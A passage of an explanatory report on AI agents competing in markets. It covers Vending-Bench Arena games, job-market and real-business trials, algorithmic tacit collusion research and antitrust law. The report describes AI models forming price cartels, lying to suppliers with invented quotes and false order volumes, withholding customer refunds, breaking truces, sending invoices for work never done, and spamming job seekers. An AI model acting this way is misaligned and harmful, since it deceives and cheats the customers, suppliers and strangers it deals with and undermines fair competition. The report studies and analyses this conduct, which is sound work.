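A gain of a few dollars matters more if an agent can repeat it often. Liang and Xu report that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers. A company that size can spread the cost of finding the best agent over all those contracts, whereas a small supplier may negotiate with the company only once a year. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that dealings between agents could eventually outnumber those that involve people.

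Repetition alone gives the owner a higher income, but not necessarily a larger share of the market. Suppose two dealers in second-hand goods start with $1,000 each. The first has a weaker agent, which buys items for $20 and resells them for $22. The second dealer's agent buys for $2.45 less and sells for $2.68 more, as Opus did in Project Deal, so it buys at $17.55 and sells at $24.68. If both dealers put all their money into stock, the first earns 10 percent each time the stock sells out, and the second earns 41 percent.

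The table shows the stronger dealer's share of their combined trading money.

| Times the stock has sold | Both reinvest all profits | The same, but the weaker dealer gets the better agent after five rounds | Both withdraw all profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 68% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 77% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 77% | 50% |

If both withdraw their profits, the stronger dealer earns about four times as much as its rival but does not grow. Reinvestment lets it grow to nine times its rival's size. Upgrading the weaker dealer stops the gap from widening but does not close it. The leader then stays ahead because it has more money, not because it is more skilled.

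This example overstates the stronger dealer's gains. To reach about $21,500 after nine rounds, it would need roughly five times the value of all the trade in the real office market, and it would run out of underpriced bikes long before then. Its customers could also get better agents of their own, which would shrink its margins. An agent may also lose its advantage when it deals with the same partners repeatedly. In *E-Commerce Bench*, 16 of the 18 models tended to pay more when they bought the same item again from the same honest supplier.

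### If everyone could use the better agent

Strong models are cheap, which is the simplest objection to the idea that better negotiators will dominate. The most expensive models in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues cost $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes.) A negotiation that involved reading 50,000 tokens and writing 5,000 would cost 14 cents, which someone buying a $20 item would gladly pay to save $2.45.

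Small models can also learn to bargain better. Bergemann and colleagues trained two of them on examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but led them to close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the extra share. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to supply agents, which should help spread good ones.

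Cheap access to strong negotiating agents makes outcomes more equal only if people use them, and those who don't notice a bad deal have no reason to switch. Shahidi and colleagues point out that users weigh the quality of an agent's decisions against the effort it saves them, so some may knowingly settle for a worse negotiator. Zhu and colleagues worry about shoppers who use small models on their phones to bargain with merchants' large ones. Published tests could help users compare agents, but Liang and Xu's results imply that a useful ranking would have to score buying and selling separately and test each agent against several companies' models.

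Developers could also build restraint into their agents. 凤凰网, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while keeping the outcome of a negotiation fair. If both sides' agents showed such restraint, a difference in skill would matter less. But an owner who wanted the lowest price would have a reason to pick an agent without it.

Another option is to replace haggling with an auction. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets run by AI agents could worsen inequality, and consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. Suppose each buyer submits a secret bid for a bike, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Like deferred acceptance for school places, this auction is strategy-proof, so a simple agent that bids what the bike is worth to its owner does as well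 as a more capable one.

A stronger agent still has to know what an item is worth to its owner. In Project Swap, the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly. After a five-minute chat, an agent could tell which of two books its owner would prefer 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A company can give its agent exact costs and sales records, so it may keep an advantage over shoppers even when both sides use the same model.

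## Which AI agents win when they run rival businesses?

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents, has models run simulated vending machines, both alone and against each other. A shop that buys cheaply can still fail if it charges too much, runs out of stock or pays a supplier who never delivers, so the test measures how well models handle all of these together.

### Vending machines side by side

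Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which a model gets $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. It finds wholesalers, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the model, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. The model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

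In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade goods and send money, but each is scored on its own balance. According to TechFeed, the models know their rivals are AI systems, but human pseudonyms hide which model is which. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers almost always choose the cheapest option.

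The agents start with the same money in the same place, so a lead is some evidence about the model. They don't have equal computing power, since the score ignores what each model costs to run. The games also have no working referee. Agents can complain to "management", but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint in the July games got the same automatic reply and led to no action.

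### Results in 2026

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and its own predecessor, Opus 4.5. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three into a price cartel, a group of sellers that agree on what to charge. The table gives the later games. The June results come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the July balances from TechFeed, and the September results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

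| Games | Result | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| May | Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June (5 games) | Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations and GPT-5.5 never did |
| July (6 games) | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
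| September (4 games) | GPT-6 Sol came first with $10,530, ahead of Opus 5.5 on $8,094 and Grok 4.7 on $7,930 | None |

Lower prices probably explain part of GPT-5.5's success. In May, Opus 4.8 charged well above its competitors for a Coke, so they could take its customers without any special skill. It refused to lower its price even when its sales stopped, citing "premium positioning".

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games in September. That is weak evidence that it is the best player, because one of three equally good players would win at least three of four games about a third of the time. Its average lead of more than $2,400 is better evidence, as is its single-player average of $14,428, compared with $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. Higher spending on computing doesn't explain its wins, since a single-player year cost $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5.

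Even so, GPT-6 Sol ended with only about 40 percent of the three models' combined money. That was the largest share, but its rivals also made good profits.

A model that runs a business well alone may not be the best competitor. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the single-player version and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished ahead, by only about $400, when they met in July. (TechRepublic mistakenly gives the $11,182 as a result against competitors.)

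### Sorting the tactics

Whether a cartel breaks the rules depends on which rules apply. Opus 4.8 concluded that the simulation allowed rivals to coordinate prices by message. It may have been right, since the game lets agents collaborate, but the same agreement between real American shops would be illegal. The table sorts the tactics from the single-player and Arena games by how acceptable they would be in real trade.

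| Status | Tactics |
|---|---|
| Lawful | Charging less than rivals; finding cheaper suppliers; haggling hard but truthfully; keeping the machine full |
| Unlawful, or probably so | Agreeing with rivals on prices or on who sells what; inventing other suppliers' quotes to get a discount; hiding a supplier's duplicate shipment; refusing refunds due to customers |
| Disputed | Breaking a price-fixing agreement; making a rival depend on one's own supplies; threatening a price war |

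An experienced shopkeeper would be familiar with all of the lawful tactics, and price fixing is much older than computers. The agents in these games came up with nothing like Eurisko's fleet, which won with a design that experts in its game had laughed at.

One disputed tactic was to propose a minimum price and then undercut it. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when all three models were paying $1.50. As soon as the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026). Suppose that 90 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest machine. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each serves 30 customers and makes a daily profit of $19.50. A seller that drops to $2.14 serves all 90 and makes $57.60 a day until the others match its price. After that it makes $19.20, only 30 cents less than under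 the cartel.

Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. It accused its rival, GPT-5.6 Sol, of manipulation but chose not to report it because it considered the price cut competition, not fraud. When Opus 5 then matched the $2.14 price, GPT-5.6 Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 (Сизов, 2026, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*).

Opus 5 had a point, since the agreement was the unlawful part and breaking it made drinks cheaper. But GPT-5.6 Sol gained from the price cut only because it had first persuaded its rivals to charge more, so that profit doesn't count as a lawful win. A seller could get the same benefit lawfully by staying out of a cartel and undercutting its members, and GPT-5.5 was in a position to do that in June.

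Supplying a rival is also lawful in itself. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor its wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. A small trader might be allowed to offer such a deal, but a dominant firm that used its control of supplies to restrain a competitor could face an antitrust case.

### Did misconduct pay?

Fable 5 started all of the cartels in June but came last, behind GPT-5.5, which never joined one. This makes sense because a cartel raises its members' prices together, which gives the organiser no lead over the other members, and any seller outside the cartel can take its customers. Fable 5 might still have earned more than it would have without the cartels, but the ranking doesn't show whether it did.

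In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

Withholding refunds saved Opus 5 very little. Across the six games in July, it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, according to TechRepublic. The difference was about $108 a game, and Opus 5 finished about $400 behind. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

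There is better evidence that lying to suppliers worked. After one supplier refused Opus 5.5 a discount, the model told another that it was already paying the discounted prices, and the second supplier matched them. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got 40 percent off by falsely claiming to order more than 500 units a month exclusively from one supplier. Opus 4.7, which used similar tactics, talked suppliers down to about half the price that the more honest Opus 4.8 accepted. But honesty may not be why Opus 4.8 paid more, because it had other weaknesses. In one run, it sent more than $9,000 to a fraudulent "membership" scheme.

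A model can also do very well without lying. GPT-6 Astra had the highest single-player average in September, $15,515, and Andon Labs never caught it lying. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers, earned 7 percent less but cost an eighth as much to run. Opus 5.5, which gave up cartels, earned less than Opus 5 in the single-player version, but giving up cartels can't be the cause because a single player has nobody to collude with.

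All these comparisons are between different models, which differ in much more than honesty. A better experiment would run the same model many times, randomly decide in each run whether it may lie or collude, and include a management that sometimes punishes offenders. Opus 4.8 once turned down a cartel because it was "probably against the rules", so the threat of a penalty might change who cheats and who wins. Every Arena winner whose balance appears above had either proposed a cartel or lied to suppliers, so the size of a purely lawful lead is unknown.

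### A job market without messages

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) tests strategy more cleanly, using a simulated job market in which agents cannot message each other and so cannot agree on prices. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains one of its skills. Nobody can observe an agent's true skill. Clients see only its reputation for each kind of job, which depends mostly on its recent work.

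In the main experiments, the platform scores each bid by multiplying two numbers, then adds some random noise:

(reputation)^0.6 × (client's budget ÷ bid)^0.4

An agent with a reputation of 0.9 that bids the full budget scores 0.94. A rival with a reputation of 0.7 scores 0.81 with the same bid, and must lower its bid to about 69 percent of the budget to match the first agent's score. A version of deferred acceptance, the method Boston adopted for assigning school places, then assigns the jobs.

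Eight AI models competed with two simple programs that followed fixed rules. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share, 15.0 percent, just ahead of the company's GPT-5 with 14.2 percent. GPT-OSS-120B did this by charging less, with winning bids that averaged 55 percent of the budget, compared with 74 percent for GPT-5. The fixed-rule programs took 7.1 and 5.2 percent, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did worse than both with 3.7 percent.

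No agent could have dominated this market, because each round offered 16 jobs and an agent could take at most three, or about 19 percent. The leaders' similar shares may therefore reflect this limit more than their abilities.

Chiu and colleagues then prompted some agents to assess their own competitiveness, study their rivals and plan several rounds ahead. All the agents in this experiment ran on GPT-5. Over 25 markets, agents with this strategic prompt averaged a 14.3 percent market share, while agents with two standard prompts averaged 9.7 and 9.3 percent. To test whether prompt length explained the difference, the researchers compared the strategic prompt with other structured prompts of about the same length. The strategic prompt's share of that market was 6.1 percent, compared with an average of 4.2 percent for relevant alternatives and 2.8 percent for irrelevant ones.

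This is good evidence that strategy can give agents a lawful advantage, because the model and the rules stayed the same and the agents could not form a cartel. The strategic agents also adapted sensibly to simulated recessions, training in 25.3 percent of rounds, up from 8.9 percent in normal times, and returning to bidding when budgets recovered. But their advantage came from a prompt, which a rival could copy if it leaked.

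The strategic agents weren't always skilled enough to beat rivals with established reputations either. When one kind of job suddenly became more valuable, they moved towards it faster than the others, but went back to their old speciality when the incumbents outbid them.

### How a leader emerges without strategy

A market can become concentrated even if no agent has a strategy. Chiu and colleagues also simulated 100 agents that acted at random. With only one kind of job, the Gini coefficient was 0.70, which indicates high inequality. With 64 kinds, it fell to 0.24 because agents could build separate reputations in different niches.

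AI workers make this problem worse because a company can run many copies of an agent at once, so the agent can take every job it wins. The best human freelancer has to turn work away, which leaves jobs that help others build a reputation. A platform could reduce concentration by capping the number of jobs per agent, although clients would then sometimes get their second choice.

Customers' habits have a similar effect. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who could ask factual questions of several AI models, which did nothing except answer. Users became more likely to choose a model again after it answered correctly, and less likely after it answered wrongly.

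The researchers ran the market twice, each time starting with six models and adding a seventh halfway through. Alibaba's Qwen3, which had the best score on the underlying test, joined late in one run. In the other, Qwen3 was there from the start and DeepSeek V3.2, an average performer, joined late. The table compares the second halves of the two runs, when all seven models were competing. The last column shows what the shares would be if they were proportional to test scores.

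| | Qwen3 came late | Qwen3 was there from the start | Proportional to test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 36.0% | 57.8% | 28.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 29.4% | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.6% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| Sum of squared shares, all seven models | 2,430 | 3,789 | 1,800 |

Qwen3 got more than its proportional share in both runs, but it got more than half only when it started early. Its share was about 22 percentage points higher in that run, against the same rivals. Starting early made almost no difference to DeepSeek, so an early start seems to have helped a model that was already better than the rest. Part of the gap could be luck, since there were only ten users.

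Qwen3 won its 57.8 percent share without a brilliant strategy or foul play, and its users could have left at any time. To learn whether it was really dominant, the researchers would have to make its answers worse for a while and see whether the users stayed.

### Real customers

In all these simulations, the customers are already there. A new business has to find customers, and leading AI models have so far done badly at this.

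On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs began a contest in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and email, and could create other agents to help them. They were not allowed to contact strangers to make sales. The agents had to offer easy refunds and deliver, within 24 hours, something a customer couldn't get simply by asking a chatbot.

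All 15 businesses lost money. The figures below come from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, but Andon Labs attributed this more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten every contestant. Ranking by profit over three days rewards caution, because advertising costs money immediately, while a reputation takes longer to bring in revenue.

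Ranking by sales would have given Claude 11 of the 12, or 92 percent. That isn't a dominant position either, because the businesses sold things as different as funeral programmes and translations, so they hardly competed for the same customers, and Claude's five businesses lost $1,013 in total.

Agents behaved worse in an earlier test with looser rules. In September, Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None of them earned any revenue. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it hadn't done, and that Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. The experimenters voided the invoices immediately, so nobody knows whether any would have been paid. The agents spent only $360 on their businesses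 but used about $2,800 of computing, a cost that the vending-machine scores leave out.

These trials make a sudden takeover by an AI start-up look unlikely with the models of late 2026. They are less informative about slower growth. Few human founders would make a profit in three days either, and neither test had a human team for comparison. The agents also started with little money and no customers.

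Agents that run an established business may do much better. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company's real office vending machine, which used to fail in comic ways, had become almost boring after six months. A year on, he doubted that people could do much better. He was judging his own company's work, and matching a good human manager of one machine doesn't show that an agent could dominate a market. But the office machine has customers nearby, as the simulated ones do. A large retailer that handed its pricing and purchasing to an agent would also start with customers, so the Arena may be a better guide to how that agent would do than the 15 failed start-ups are.

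## Can AI sellers keep prices high without an illegal agreement?

The vending-machine agents that fixed prices did so by exchanging messages. If real shops did the same, their messages would give a prosecutor plenty of evidence. Sellers can also hold prices above the competitive level without ever communicating. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is usually legal.

The two lamp shops could keep prices high without an agreement if they competed every day. If both charge $10 and South then cuts its price to $9, South earns $300 that day instead of $200. Suppose North responds to any cut by charging $9 for the next three days and then goes back to $10. South's best reply on those days is also $9, which earns it $150 a day, $50 less than at the old prices. South therefore gains $100 on the day of the cut and loses $150 over the next three. If South expects this response, it keeps its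 price at $10, and neither shop has to contact the other.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether simple programs would learn such strategies on their own. The programs started with no information about their market and could not communicate. They used Q-learning, a basic method of learning by trial and error.

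A Q-learning seller keeps a table of estimates. Each entry covers one combination of the two prices charged in the last period and a price that the program could charge now. With 15 possible prices, there are 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each one estimates the total profit, now and later, from choosing that price in that situation. After every period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

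new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best estimate for the next period)

The last term makes collusion possible. A price cut raises this period's profit, but if the rival then lowers its own price, the program's best estimate for the next period is low. The estimate for cutting the price therefore falls each time a cut leads the rival to respond this way.

The programs choose prices at random at first, then do so less and less often. After 100,000 periods they choose randomly 67 percent of the time, and after a million periods only 2 percent. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions. A session normally ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

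The table shows the average profit gain, which is 0 percent if the sellers earn the profit of a one-period Nash equilibrium and 100 percent if they earn as much as a monopolist that owned them all.

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three identical sellers | 64% |
| Four identical sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Two sellers, with large random changes in demand | 70% |
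| Two sellers that value a dollar next period at only 35 cents today | 16% |

High profits alone don't prove collusion, since programs that had learned badly might also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore took pairs of programs that had settled on high prices and forced one to cut its price for one period. In a typical case, the cost was 1, the competitive price was about 1.47, and both programs had been charging 1.78. The other program punished the cut by dropping its own price to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices gradually. Most punishments ended after five to seven periods, and the forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

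Programs with no memory of past prices, which therefore could not punish rivals, ended up charging close to the competitive price. So did programs that gave little weight to future profits. This is strong evidence that the punishments kept prices high in the main experiment.

In about half of the sessions, each program was already using the most profitable strategy against the other. On average, a cleverer seller that replaced one program and played perfectly would have earned only 0.2 percent more. Customers paid more, but the high prices protected the less efficient firm instead of helping the more efficient one to dominate. When costs differed, the seller with higher costs got a disproportionate share of the gain from collusion.

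### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) showed that prices can stay high even if a regulator bans programs that punish price cuts.

In the paper's main model, two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. A customer will pay up to $1 and buys from whichever seller is cheaper. If prices are in whole cents, ordinary competition pushes them down to two cents or less. Suppose the first seller sets its prices with a no-regret learner, an algorithm that over time earns about as much as the best single price would have earned. The second seller ignores its rival and picks a random price between 1 cent and $1 every day.

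The learner's best price against this rival is 50 cents. At that price, it makes the sale on about half of the days and earns an average of 25 cents a day. The second seller makes the sale whenever its random price is below 50 cents and earns an average of about 12 cents a day. Customers therefore pay an average of about 37 cents, although neither seller has threatened the other.

The second seller can do even better by setting the odds of its random prices so that the learner averages about 37 cents at any price from 37 cents to just under $1. A slight adjustment then makes the learner prefer the top of that range. The learner sells only on the roughly 37 percent of days when the second seller charges even more. On the other days the second seller makes the sale at a lower price. Across all days, it also averages about 37 cents, and customers pay an average of about 74 cents.

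The 74-cent figure comes from numerical calculations, while the general proofs guarantee only a much smaller fraction of the monopoly price. The model also assumes that customers keep buying at any price up to $1. But the result is hard to dismiss as a mistake by one of the sellers. If the learner has no swap regret, the stronger guarantee that protects it from manipulation, neither seller can gain a meaningful amount in the long run by switching to another algorithm.

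Prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use no-swap-regret learners, or if both use common mean-based methods such as exponential weights. A rule requiring approved algorithms would therefore have to apply to both sellers. If it applied to only one, the other could profit from a fixed schedule of random prices that looks harmless by itself.

### The seller that reprices fastest

Fast repricing can also keep prices high. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that some large online retailers change their prices more often than their rivals and respond automatically to their rivals' price changes. A slow retailer that knows this has less reason to cut its price, because the fast one will respond before the cut has won many customers.

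Suppose two sellers each sell 12 units, minus 2 for every dollar of their own price, plus 1 for every dollar of their rival's price. The goods cost nothing to supply. The table compares the equilibrium when both sellers set prices at the same time with the result when one seller can see the other's price and immediately choose its most profitable reply.

| | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
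| Each seller, if both choose at once | $4.00 | 8.00 | $32.00 |
| Slow seller | $4.29 | 7.50 | $32.14 |
| Fast seller | $4.07 | 8.14 | $33.15 |

The slow seller raises its price because it knows the fast seller's price will follow. Both sellers earn more at the higher prices, but the fast one gets most of the gain. The advantage here goes to the firm that moves last, unlike in the Cournot example, where firms chose quantities and the first to commit had the advantage.

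In a letter to Britain's competition authority, MacKay and Brown warned that a fast algorithm can raise everyone's prices yet look competitive to an investigator who examines only the fast seller, because that seller's prices are the lowest in the market. They also reported that in March 2021 one company charged $249 a month for repricing within 90 seconds and $79 for hourly repricing. A rival can therefore buy the same speed, as trading firms can on a stock exchange.

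A fast seller can gain more if it also commits to a rule. Suppose North checks South's price every few seconds, charges $10 while South does, and switches to $9 as soon as South cuts. South can no longer earn $300 by cutting its price, because North matches the cut before the customers arrive. South would earn only $150, so it stays at $10 even if it cares only about today's profit.

In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) analysed a general version of this idea and found that one fast firm can raise prices substantially even when its rival cannot collude. The fast firm can earn more than its share of the profits from collusion, and customers can end up worse off than if the firms had colluded. Because one firm imposes the outcome, this is closer to a lawful dominant position than to ordinary tacit collusion, though the fast seller in the numerical example above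 has only 52 percent of sales.

### Language models and the wording of a prompt

Q-learning programs start with no knowledge, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in almost the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices, along with its own sales and profits, then wrote down plans for its next turn and chose a price. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a program.

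The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both prompts began with the same text. The first then repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the second encouraged it to try risky or aggressive strategies and said that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, where profits came close to those of a monopolist.

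The second prompt seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. Agents with the first prompt wrote more about maintaining prices and avoiding price wars, while those with the second wrote more about undercutting. The second prompt did not simply supply missing information, since agents with the first prompt could also state, when asked, that a lower price would increase sales.

To test whether these written plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulations to an early period and replaced an agent's plan. A sentence warning against price wars raised the agent's next price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup, and a sentence recommending undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. The changes were modest, so fear of a price war is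 probably only part of the reason for the high prices.

The agents also tended to follow each other's prices. When a competitor's price was $1 higher, an agent's price in the next period tended to be about 10 cents higher with the first prompt and about 2 cents higher with the second. This pattern is weaker evidence of punishment than an agent's response to a forced price cut. Fish and colleagues repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 and again found high prices, so that result does not depend on using an old model.

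An owner could cause this without meaning to, since few would see any danger in telling an agent to protect long-run profit. Asking the agent about the risk is no safeguard. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

### Constraining the largest firms

Regulators may not need to control every seller to prevent high prices. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested GPT-4 agents that chose how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs. In nine runs with two firms, average prices were usually 10 to 80 percent above the Nash equilibrium. When GPT-4 instead faced a simple program that always chose the most profitable response to GPT-4's output in the previous period, the price settled at the equilibrium level.

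The researchers then created a market of five firms with initial shares of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 percent. When GPT-4 ran all five, average prices were 12 to 32 percent above equilibrium. The four larger firms held back production, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium amount and earned over twice its equilibrium profit. As with Calvano and colleagues' programs, the high prices especially benefited a weaker firm.

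Replacing the largest firm's agent with the simple program lowered the price. Replacing the agents of the two largest firms, which together had 60 percent of the market, lowered it almost to the equilibrium. This would appeal to a regulator, who could leave small firms alone, but each version was run only three times.

The remedy would also be harder to apply outside a simulation. The simple program used the exact formula for demand and costs, which a real regulator would have to estimate. And if the firms in this experiment had set prices instead of quantities, a rival could have exploited a firm that had to give the best short-run reply, as the slow seller does when it raises its price in the example above.

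Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents held back production deliberately. Their evidence is that the agents invested almost optimally and could find the equilibrium against simpler opponents. This makes incompetence less likely but does not rule it out, because learning is harder against a rival that is also changing its behaviour. The researchers also did not force an agent to expand production to see whether the others would punish it.

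### Is the learning too slow or too fragile?

Q-learning is far too slow for most shops. With one group of settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle. That is 97 years if prices change every hour, and eight years if they change every five minutes. Fish and colleagues cite den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) among the critics who doubt that firms would adopt programs that are so slow to train and so easy for competitors to exploit.

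Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise well before learning is complete, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent, which shows that most of the coordination was specific to the old pair. The programs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but even that would be slow in a market where prices change once a day.

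Experiments with language models are a better answer to the objection about speed. Fish and colleagues' agents needed no special training and reached high prices within 300 periods, which is less than two weeks if prices change hourly.

Differences between firms may also hinder collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, doubts that prices alone can carry enough information for unequal sellers to agree on how to share the gains. The simulations suggest that these differences make collusion less profitable but don't prevent it. A competitor that repeatedly entered and left Calvano and colleagues' simulated market at random was more disruptive. The average profit gain fell below 60 percent, and many price cuts became profitable.

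In financial markets, where programs can interact millions of times in a few days, even slow learners may have enough time to learn. Fish and colleagues describe a study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), who found that Q-learning programs trading as speculators can keep their profits above the competitive level. The theorems about market selection do not cover such markets.

The best-known evidence from real sellers comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in their pricing behaviour. Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose at those with local competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

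If the software had merely helped stations judge demand, it should also have raised margins at stations with no competitor. It did not, which suggests that it weakened competition. The results also fit collusion between programs better than an advantage from one seller's faster pricing, which should appear when only one station adopts the software. But the study was done without access to the programs' inner workings, so it doesn't show whether they had learned to punish price cuts.

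### What the law treats as an agreement

American and European cartel law both require some form of contact or understanding between firms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that courts have interpreted the Act to require an agreement to coordinate prices. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without making a full agreement. Article 101 still leaves each firm free to adapt to what its rivals do.

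This gap exists partly for a practical reason. A court can order two shops to stop discussing prices, but it can hardly order South to ignore how North reacted to its last price cut. Calvano and colleagues add that competition authorities have been lenient partly because they thought tacit collusion was very hard for people to achieve. That reason becomes weaker if software makes tacit collusion easier.

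Arunachaleswaran and colleagues raise the possibility that a court could treat a program that punishes price cuts as communicating a threat. Their own example would escape such a rule because the second seller's prices never respond to the first seller's. The authorities have made clear, though, that firms cannot simply blame their software. Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

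The largest recent case concerns a more familiar kind of coordination. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued RealPage, which sells software that landlords use to set rents, and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. The renters alleged that the software let landlords collude to raise rents. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026.

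Government cases have continued alongside the renters' case. A judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents covered by the private settlements (Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). RealPage also settled with the federal government and accepted limits on how it uses competing landlords' private data. RealPage argued that this settlement also ended the states' claims, but a group of states disputed that (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

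These settlements give landlords a strong reason to avoid sharing private data through a common supplier, but they do much less to restrain independent pricing programs. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study had no common supplier and saw only each other's prices, so limits on private data would not have affected them.

California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, goes further. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts at the outset that tend to rule out independent action.

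AB 325 would not cover two shops whose separate programs had learned to keep prices high. If both shops used the same language model, a court might have to decide whether a general-purpose model counts as a common pricing algorithm. A plaintiff would still have to prove an agreement or coercion. Brown and MacKay call their fast seller's strategy "coercion", but that seller uses its own program and does not make its rival adopt a recommended price.

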